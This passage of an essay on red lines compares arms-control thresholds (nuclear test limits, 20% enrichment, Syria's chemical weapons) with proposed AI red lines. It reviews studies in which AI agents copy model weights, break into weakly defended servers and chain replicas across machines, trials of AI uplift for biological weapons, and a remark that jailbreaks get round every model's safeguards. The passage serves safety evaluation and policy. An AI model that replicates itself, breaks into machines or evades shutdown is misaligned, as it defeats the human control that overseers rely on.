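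Better data could have settled the argument sooner. The treaty required both countries to exchange the yields of past tests, but only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify it partly because they doubted the measurements. The exchange took place in 1988. President Reagan had meanwhile asked for measurements made on site with a cable buried near the bomb. In a joint experiment in Nevada that year, American cable measurements gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American explosion, while Soviet seismologists far away estimated 140. The American government said the test had complied with the treaty, and the Senate approved ratification in 1990.

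The limit probably held, but it didn't restrict much. The two countries carried out roughly 500 tests between 1976 and 1990. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that officials who opposed any further limits exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine wasn't neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that campaigned for such a ban, but the treaty's history supports at least part of the argument. The two governments spent years disputing measurements near 150 kilotons rather than whether 150 was the right number.

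### Why test-ban negotiators chose zero

Talks on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the five main nuclear powers privately discussed which small explosions to keep allowing:

| Country | Largest yield it wanted to permit, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
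| United Kingdom | About 45 kg |
| Russia | 10 tonnes |
| France | 100–300 tonnes |
| China | Perhaps 500 tonnes, if there had to be a limit |

The highest figure was more than 250,000 times the lowest. The American figure came from a safety standard for warheads, under which a sharp blow, such as from a bullet, must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kg. France wanted a much higher limit because it had not yet perfected its computer simulations. The countries had good reasons for their own numbers, but those reasons did not give other countries grounds to accept the same limits.

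Countries without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban with no exceptions. Their position hardened in 1995, when China tested a bomb days after they had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and France announced a new series of tests, which led consumers in several countries to boycott French wine. In the United States, the Pentagon was pushing for a 500-tonne limit, but a panel of scientists reported that tests below a kiloton would add little to the safety of the arsenal. France accepted a zero limit on 10 August. President Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban the next day, and predicted in his *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that this would speed up the talks. Britain, China and Russia had agreed by May 1996, and the treaty opened for signature that September.

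This only partly fits Schelling's argument that "none" is easier to agree on than "some". Zero had been the obvious option from the start, and the nuclear powers had spent a year and a half trying to avoid it. UNIDIR suggests that the other countries might have accepted a very low limit if the talks had moved faster in 1994. Zero became acceptable when small tests turned out to have little value and to be politically damaging. Clinton also attached conditions, including generous funding for the weapons laboratories and a readiness to leave the treaty if the laboratories could no longer vouch for a critical weapon.

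A limit of zero was easier to agree on, but it is harder to monitor than a limit of a few hundred tonnes. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Countries can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In hard rock, this reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne test might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at some former test sites, where they have records of earlier tests for comparison.

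In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had recorded two tiny events that day, twelve seconds apart, but its head said their cause could not be determined from the data. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and China denies it. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

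A zero limit makes one part of verification easier. Once inspectors establish that an explosion was nuclear, they know it broke the rule without having to measure its size. Under the 150-kiloton limit, everybody knew that the Soviet tests were nuclear but still argued about their size for years.

Even a limit of zero needs a definition. The nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which leaves them free to run experiments that stop short of one. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* points out that "zero yield" and "very low yield" can blur in practice, and that governments can call a test an experiment. But the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself is a physical threshold, and an AI's time horizon has no comparable one.

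The ban has held fairly well for a treaty that is not in force. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea has openly tested, and none of the three had signed the treaty. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that none of the 188 signatories is openly violating it. But President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that an American official said in February that the country was ready to carry out low-yield tests to match those it suspects China of conducting. An accusation that nobody can confirm could therefore end a moratorium that the United States has kept since 1992. In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026), which might eventually make such disputes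 easier to settle.

### The 20 percent line for uranium

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bomb makers prefer more than 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched at 20% or more.

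Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace this number to a memo from 1954. Lawrence Hafstad, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had to recommend what reactor fuel the country could safely export. He considered 10% uranium "safe in any quantity". But research reactors worked better with 20%, so he was willing to export that too, as long as no country held enough for a one-kiloton bomb. He estimated this amount as

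M = 2/C^1.7 kilograms

where C is the fraction of uranium-235. The formula gives 31 kg at 20% enrichment and 2.3 kg at 93%.

Officials soon dropped the limit on quantity because a single exported reactor could hold 20 to 30 kg. In 1958 they also abandoned the 20% limit, and by 1978 the United States had exported almost 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for research reactors. When worries about the spread of nuclear weapons grew in the late 1970s, the United States went back to the 20% limit but did not restore Hafstad's limit on quantity. A 1980 international study described 20% as an "internationally recognized" barrier, and by then precedent seems to have mattered more than the original calculation.

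The 20% enrichment limit later acquired a better technical defence. *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion* (Glaser, 2005) reviewed the case for reactor fuel just under 20%, considering both the fresh uranium and the plutonium produced as the reactor runs. Less enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium that a country could also use in a bomb. An arbitrary limit can therefore turn out to be sensible, although nobody should count on this.

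The line marks roughly where a uranium bomb becomes possible in theory. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, estimates that a bomb would need more than 200 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, compared with about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Hafstad's figures are much lower because he assumed a small bomb of the type that needs the least material.

But 20% is much closer to weapons-grade than it sounds. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If no uranium-235 were lost, a plant would reach 20% after removing 965 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms, leaving 28.

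Engineers measure the effort of sorting the isotopes in separative work units, or SWU. To make 1 kg of product with a uranium-235 fraction p, a plant takes in F kg of feed with fraction f and leaves W kg of waste with fraction w. The work required is

V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material becomes purer in either isotope. If the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, it needs about 202 SWU to make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. If it enriches to 20% first, it needs 4.7 kg of the 20% material, which takes 182 SWU to produce, or 90% of the total.

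| Enrichment of starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 kg | 0% |
| 5% | 19.7 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.55 kg | 97% |

The figures for 5% and 60% come from Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, and the 20% figure follows from the same formula. A country that stays just below 20% has only a tenth of the enrichment work for a bomb left to do, though it may look four fifths of the way short of one.

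Iran has shown how far a country can go without breaking a general rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a member can enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes if it declares the material and accepts inspections. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried to add a limit by drawing a red line on a cartoon bomb at the UN. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough 20% enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. Iran kept its stock of 20% uranium gas below that amount, partly by converting some of it to reactor fuel material, but continued to install centrifuges.

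Iran accepted a much lower limit on uranium enrichment, 3.67%, in a 2015 agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limit in steps, reaching 60% in 2021. This broke the terms of the agreement, though Iran argued that the American withdrawal entitled it to respond. Enriching to 60% did not break any limit in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Holdren calculates that enriching it to weapons grade would take 1,500 separative work units (SWU) and yield enough material for 11 to 14 bombs. Iran's centrifuges could perform an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so in theory they could have finished in five to nine days. Building the bombs would have taken longer. An AI developer could similarly stay below a red line while gathering most of the hardware and methods needed to cross it quickly.

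Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month. The attacks did great damage but also disrupted verification. By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites and had never visited another plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency's estimate of the stockpile dates from June 2025, and the agency can't establish how much uranium remains or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Iran says it remains committed to its obligations but can't discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It has also raised the prospect of enriching to 90% (Stephen, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*).

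### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2012, President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of chemical weapons in war, so the line had a strong precedent. But "a whole bunch" turned a yes-or-no rule into a question of quantity, and Obama didn't say what he would do if Syria crossed the line.

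In June 2013, the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale and killed 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising military support to the rebels. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area near Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429, while other estimates were much lower. UN inspectors were already in Damascus and soon confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

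Obama prepared to launch missiles at Syria. Then the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against taking part, and he decided to ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

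Critics say Obama damaged American credibility by not attacking. His defenders answer that the threat of an attack got rid of far more chemical weapons than missiles could have destroyed. I think the defenders are right about the stockpile, but the red line still failed to prevent the Ghouta attack, and disarmament was incomplete. Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine, which countries may possess because it has many civilian uses, and they used sarin again in 2017. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the sarin attack, but Syrian forces carried out another chemical attack the following year.

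Vague wording may have encouraged the early, smaller attacks, but it can't explain the indecision after the Ghouta attack, which crossed the red line under any interpretation. Obama had not secured support for a response before he needed it. Governments that agree on an AI red line could avoid this problem by deciding in advance what the penalty is and who has the authority to impose it.

### The norm against using nuclear weapons

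No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons looks arbitrary if destructive power is all that matters. The smallest American nuclear warheads had yields of 10 to 20 tonnes of TNT, and Brown and Glaser put the largest conventional bombs at around 10 tonnes.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the line has held. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, though neither enemy had them. She uses government records to show that American leaders increasingly saw nuclear use as wrong or politically impossible. Some resented this, including Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who in 1953 wanted to break down what he considered a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. He failed, which suggests that a line can survive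 even when powerful officials think it is arbitrary.

It is hard to tell from historical cases whether leaders held back from using nuclear weapons because of moral norms, military doubts or fear of setting a precedent. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, therefore ran an experiment on the American public. Participants read about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, just over half preferred the nuclear strike, and about 77% said they would approve if the president had ordered one.

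*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented participants with a hypothetical war between the United States and Iran. Participants could support either a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers or an attack on an Iranian city intended to end the war.

| Attack on the city | Expected civilian deaths | Share who preferred it to an invasion |
|---|---|---|
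| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

Support was about 11 percentage points lower when the attack was nuclear, with the same number of civilian deaths. People therefore seem to care about the distinction, but most did not treat it as an absolute prohibition.

These results are a serious problem for the idea that public morality prevents nuclear war. They are less damaging to Tannenwald's account of how leaders think, because participants made a quick, hypothetical choice without having to deal with allies, generals or history. Press and colleagues also found that people who opposed nuclear use often worried that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons later. That practical reason to defend a line would apply even to someone who saw nothing uniquely immoral about a small nuclear bomb. An AI red line might likewise last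 without a strong taboo if developers expected one breach to lead to others.

### How AI differs

Arms control inspectors usually have something physical to count or measure. The IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, while METR's estimate of a model's time horizon may be off by a factor of two or more. Uranium is also slow to produce and impossible to copy, whereas someone who steals an AI model can make as many copies as they can store.

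The nuclear agreements also depended on very few decision-makers. Two governments negotiated the 150-kiloton limit, and five had to give up small tests before the comprehensive ban could succeed. Those governments controlled their own weapons programmes. An agreement on AI would have to bind private companies in several countries, and it would be hard to apply to models that anyone can already download.

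Finally, nuclear negotiators had much more time than AI negotiators would have. A 150-kiloton explosion was the same in 1990 as in 1974, so seismologists could keep improving their measurements while politicians argued. The comprehensive test ban took 32 months to negotiate. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow more than 400-fold over 32 months.

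## Testing the two best-known lines: autonomous replication and weapons uplift

Tests for autonomous replication and weapons uplift are only a few years old, and the models keep improving. Researchers have already reached opposite conclusions about whether AI systems can replicate themselves. Trials of weapons uplift have found anything from no clear effect to a fourfold improvement.

### The parts of replication

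To replicate without human help, an AI system must be able to obtain computing power, which may mean obtaining money first. It must also be able to get hold of its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and start a working copy on the new machine. The copy must then keep running even if somebody tries to remove it.

A system can be fairly good at every part of replication and still usually fail at the whole. Suppose there are four parts, the system gets one try at each, and success at one doesn't affect its chances at the others. If it succeeds at each part 60% of the time, it completes all four 0.6⁴ of the time, or 13%. Raising its success rate on each part to 90% raises that to 66%, about five times as high. Replication can therefore seem to appear suddenly even if the skills behind it improve gradually.

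Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which an AI agent succeeded at three stages about 80%, 53% and 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the whole attempt. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying stage and might have done worse without them.

An average over the parts can be even more misleading. A system that scored 90% on three parts and zero on the fourth would average 68%, but it could not replicate.

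### The Fudan studies and RepliBench

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the autonomous replication line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two AI systems, one using Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to replicate themselves on the local device, and then did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the Qwen system in 9 of 10.

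The systems had to find out how they were built, make a plan and fix whatever went wrong, sometimes in more than 30 steps. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between programs. The researchers chose models that anyone can download because a copy that relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched them off.

The team then tested more systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), and 11 of the 32 replicated. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. A system counted as replicating if it succeeded in at least one of its ten trials.

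Ten trials are enough to show that a system can replicate but not that it can't. A system with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten trials about 5% of the time. If a red line banned systems that succeed in 1% or more of attempts, testers would need 299 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a system was below it.

OpenAI and Google tested their own models on separate tasks related to replication and concluded that the risk was minimal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests the steps of replication separately. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining model weights and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running.

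According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these groups. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at starting copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions.

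Some RepliBench scores are based on several attempts at each task. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten attempts at each task. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a model with a 6.7% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. That success rate may be enough for a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one that somebody shuts down after its first mistake.

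### Why the verdicts differed

The Fudan team and the UK institute tested different versions of self-replication. The Fudan systems had to complete a whole replication, but onto a machine they could already use. The UK institute's RepliBench covered more of the obstacles a system would meet outside a laboratory, but tested them one at a time. A model might therefore be able to copy itself onto a suitable machine it was given, but be unable to obtain and keep one itself.

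Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed both lines of work in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated how well each study measured replication, how much of the ability it covered and how far its results would apply outside the test. The second Fudan study and RepliBench both got "reasonable" on the first question and "proceed with caution" on the other two. But the review counted the Fudan study as evidence that AI systems can replicate and RepliBench as evidence that they can't. Under the review's rules, this conflict made the overall case "speculative".

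That label reflects a conflict between two studies of models from before mid-2025, and it doesn't mean that replication is unlikely. The rule treats the studies as contradictory, but their results are compatible. A regulator would learn more from which obstacles each system had overcome than from a combined verdict.

Whether a model crosses the line also depends on the pass mark. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy treated a 50% success rate on a list of tasks as a sign of early replication ability. By that standard, the Qwen system in the first Fudan study passed easily, and the Llama system scored exactly 50%. With only ten trials, the Llama system's true success rate could have been anywhere from about 24% to 76%. A definition based on a test score also has a loophole, since a model that has the ability but scores badly because of a poor scaffold still complies with the rule.

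No test is likely to settle what would happen in the real world. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. The most realistic test of replication would be to let a system loose on the internet, which the red line is supposed to prevent.

### The 2026 results

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, came closer to a full test in May 2026. Their AI agents had to break into a server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to respond. The servers were easy targets, with a single weakness and no other defences. The table gives the reported success rates, which leave out runs in which a model refused the task, and the last column counts those runs as failures.

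| Model | Released | Success rate without refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The best models of summer 2025 passed more than 60% of the institute's separate tasks, but the two models in the table from that period almost never completed the whole sequence. Less than a year later, Opus 4.6 usually completed it. This is roughly what to expect when completing the sequence requires success at every step, though the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

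GPT-5.4 declined more than half the time, so its result depends on how refusals are treated. The same experiment could support a success rate of 33% if refusals are excluded, as they would be for a limit on capability, or 15% if they count as unsuccessful attempts, as they would for a limit on behaviour.

The Claude and GPT models also didn't copy themselves. Their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so the researchers had the agents copy a Qwen model instead. This wouldn't count as self-replication under the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to have the same functions as the original. It might not breach the IDAIS statement either, since that covers new systems of similar or greater ability and the Qwen model was weaker. But a capable system could still do a lot of harm by spreading weaker ones.

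The Qwen models copied themselves. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the runs that it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it took 2 hours and 41 minutes to make a chain of three copies on machines in different countries, with each copy starting the next. The researchers had set up all the machines, so the demonstration doesn't show that the model could find and keep machines of its own.

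The newest results come from Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published on 12 October. GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese developer Z.ai) and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

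Small models matter because they can run on cheap household devices, where nobody can stop them all by switching off a data centre. But the tests were easier than real replication. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report published by KSL, notes that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps.

| Test | What the system had to do | What made it easier | Result |
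|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a separate copy of itself | It could already use the machine | Success in 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Start a separate copy of itself | It had access to the target machine | 11 of 32 systems replicated |
| RepliBench, summer 2025 | Complete separate parts of the process | Simplified tasks, one at a time | Over 60% for the best two models |
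| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Break into a server and start a copy there | One weakness and no other defences | Up to 81% |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Complete the whole process | Some security steps removed | GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded |

AI systems have crossed any red line that only requires a system to start a copy of itself on a machine it already has access to. Several have crossed a stricter line that requires them to break into a poorly protected machine first. None of these tests shows that a system can keep replicating while people try to stop it.

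### When replication sustains itself

A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and autonomous replication has a similar threshold. Let r be the average number of working copies that each copy starts before somebody shuts it down. Arithmetic sets the threshold at r = 1, so nobody has to choose it. If r is 0.9, a hundred copies start about 90 more, those start about 81, and eventually none are left. If r is 1.1, a hundred copies grow to more than 1,000 after 25 generations.

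This is the best answer to the charge that every replication line must be arbitrary. But r depends on the defenders as well as the model. If security teams found and removed copies twice as fast, each copy might start only half as many others, and a model's r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 even though the model hadn't changed. Similarly, r could rise, for example if people connected more devices with poor security to the internet. Zhou and Freeman expect that replication across household devices might be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but hard to shut down.

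Regulators can't safely measure r in the real world, so they would have to build a mock network with typical defences and decide how quickly the simulated defenders respond. Those choices would be partly arbitrary, but they would have the clear purpose of estimating whether a population of copies would grow.

### What governments did

Governments responded to the first claims mainly with more testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led tests, including tests of replication. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models. No government made Meta or Alibaba withdraw the models in the Fudan studies, and a recall would have achieved little because people had already downloaded them.

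Companies have given replication less weight while success rates have risen. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards and that OpenAI no longer lets it delay a release. A company might reasonably think that replication is dangerous only together with other abilities, but the changes also show how easily a developer can remove a line it set for itself.

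### Why weapons uplift is a comparison

Researchers can test replication by examining one AI system, but to test weapons uplift they have to compare people. They usually divide participants randomly into two groups, give only one group access to AI, and set both the same task. Uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

Researchers can express that difference in several ways. A system that raises the success rate from 1% to 3% triples a person's chances but adds only 2 percentage points. A system that raises it from 50% to 70% multiplies the chances by only 1.4 but adds 20 points. A red line at a doubling would forbid only the first system, while a red line at 10 percentage points would forbid only the second.

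Choosing a comparison group is difficult because AI is now part of ordinary internet use. A group given only internet access can still see AI-written answers in search results unless researchers block them. If they do, they measure the effect of AI against an internet that fewer and fewer people use. If they instead give the comparison group an older model, as METR did in its pilot study, they measure only what the newer model adds.

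Results also depend on who takes part in a trial. Attendees at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished the danger that general chatbots can help more people do things that once required training from the danger that specialised biological tools may extend what experts can do. A trial with students could miss the second danger, because students might not know what to ask such a tool for.

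### What the trials found

OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All participants could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On written tasks about creating biological threats, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that experts gain more than students.

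Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, though this doesn't necessarily mean their plans were 2.5 times as likely to work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. It also criticises earlier trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

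Zhang and colleagues ran a trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems that could be done at a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert results for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the internet, on three of them.

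The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. Uplift could therefore rise just because people get better at using AI, and a model that was below a red line at release might cross it a year later without being changed.

The UK institute has also reported that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate itself rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of people succeeded without AI, 54% would have succeeded with it, which is 2.7 times the rate.

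The largest public trial in a real laboratory found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. They had no instructor and had to find their own methods. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

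Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

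| Trial | Participants | Task | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written | 0.88 and 0.25 points more out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Written plan | Score 2.5 times as high |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | Written protocol | Odds of success 4.7 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
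| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% without AI |

The last two trials used models of about the same generation, so better models don't explain the gap between the trials' results. The most likely reason is that laboratory work requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to find it less useful, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

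Suppose governments had banned any model that doubled a novice's chances of success. On Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the models of mid-2025 would have breached that limit, because even the low end of the confidence interval was above two. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the chance of completing the core tasks with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter of the chance without it to 2.6 times that chance, so a regulator couldn't have used the trial to determine whether the developers had breached the limit.

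A clearer answer would require a much larger trial. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, researchers need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each. They published their results six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models.

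The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence about late-2026 models, or about experts, teams or people with years to prepare.

### Could governments agree on a weapons line?

Even with a good test, governments would have to agree to use it. James Lewis argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that such an agreement is unrealistic. He wrote in August, after American researchers had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria and prompted new calls for an international agreement.

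Lewis thinks an agreement would need governments to see the same danger and want to act on it. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders that kind of shared fear. He sees nothing similar today, since China seems to believe it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development. He also expects negotiations to get harder with each additional participant, and Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join. China might also enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

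He adds that biological weapons are unusually hard to verify because the equipment also has peaceful uses. Earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after misreading satellite images and soil samples as evidence of weapons production.

Lewis is less convincing when he plays down the danger itself. He says that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that almost nobody has used them. This overlooks Japan's attacks on Chinese cities in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only about 6% of the novices completed the core laboratory tasks. If production is the hard part for untrained people, AI that made it easier would matter.

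The best reply is that a weapons red line could cover models that companies offer to the public without limiting what governments themselves can do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans governments from developing biological weapons. On public models, the two main rivals, the United States and China, want much the same thing. Heslop and Keep suggested in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* that the two countries start with AI that could help build chemical and biological weapons, because neither wants terrorists to have it.

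A line on public models would also be easier to verify than a ban on secret weapons work. Chinese scientists can test an American model that is on sale, and American scientists can download a Chinese one. They don't need permission to visit a laboratory, and they don't risk mistaking a civilian factory for a weapons plant. Two governments could start with this, which fits Lewis's advice to keep the number of participants small.

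This would not affect secret government programmes. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI could help monitor compliance with the convention, for instance by looking for signs of engineered organisms in surveillance data. They also warn that states could use AI to work out what such monitoring would miss (DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano, 2025). A report from NTI includes the more modest argument that openness can't prove compliance but can make governments more confident in each other.

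Lewis is probably right that a broad treaty on AI and biological weapons is out of reach for now. His argument is much weaker against a narrow agreement on public models, although the two governments would still have to agree on the trial, the participants and the uplift threshold.

### What outside inspectors could check

Unreleased models are harder to verify. An outsider has to know that the model exists, get access to it and bring out its full ability. A rival government may doubt what the company says about each of these.

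Ordinary customer access isn't enough for a good capability test. The model may refuse the task, as GPT-5.4 often did, and then the tester learns little about what it could do. Testers can get around refusals with jailbreaks, and in every system it has tested, the AI Security Institute has found one that works across many kinds of harmful request. But companies keep making this harder. Finding such a jailbreak took ten minutes of expert work for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A company could save inspectors this work by giving them a version without safeguards.

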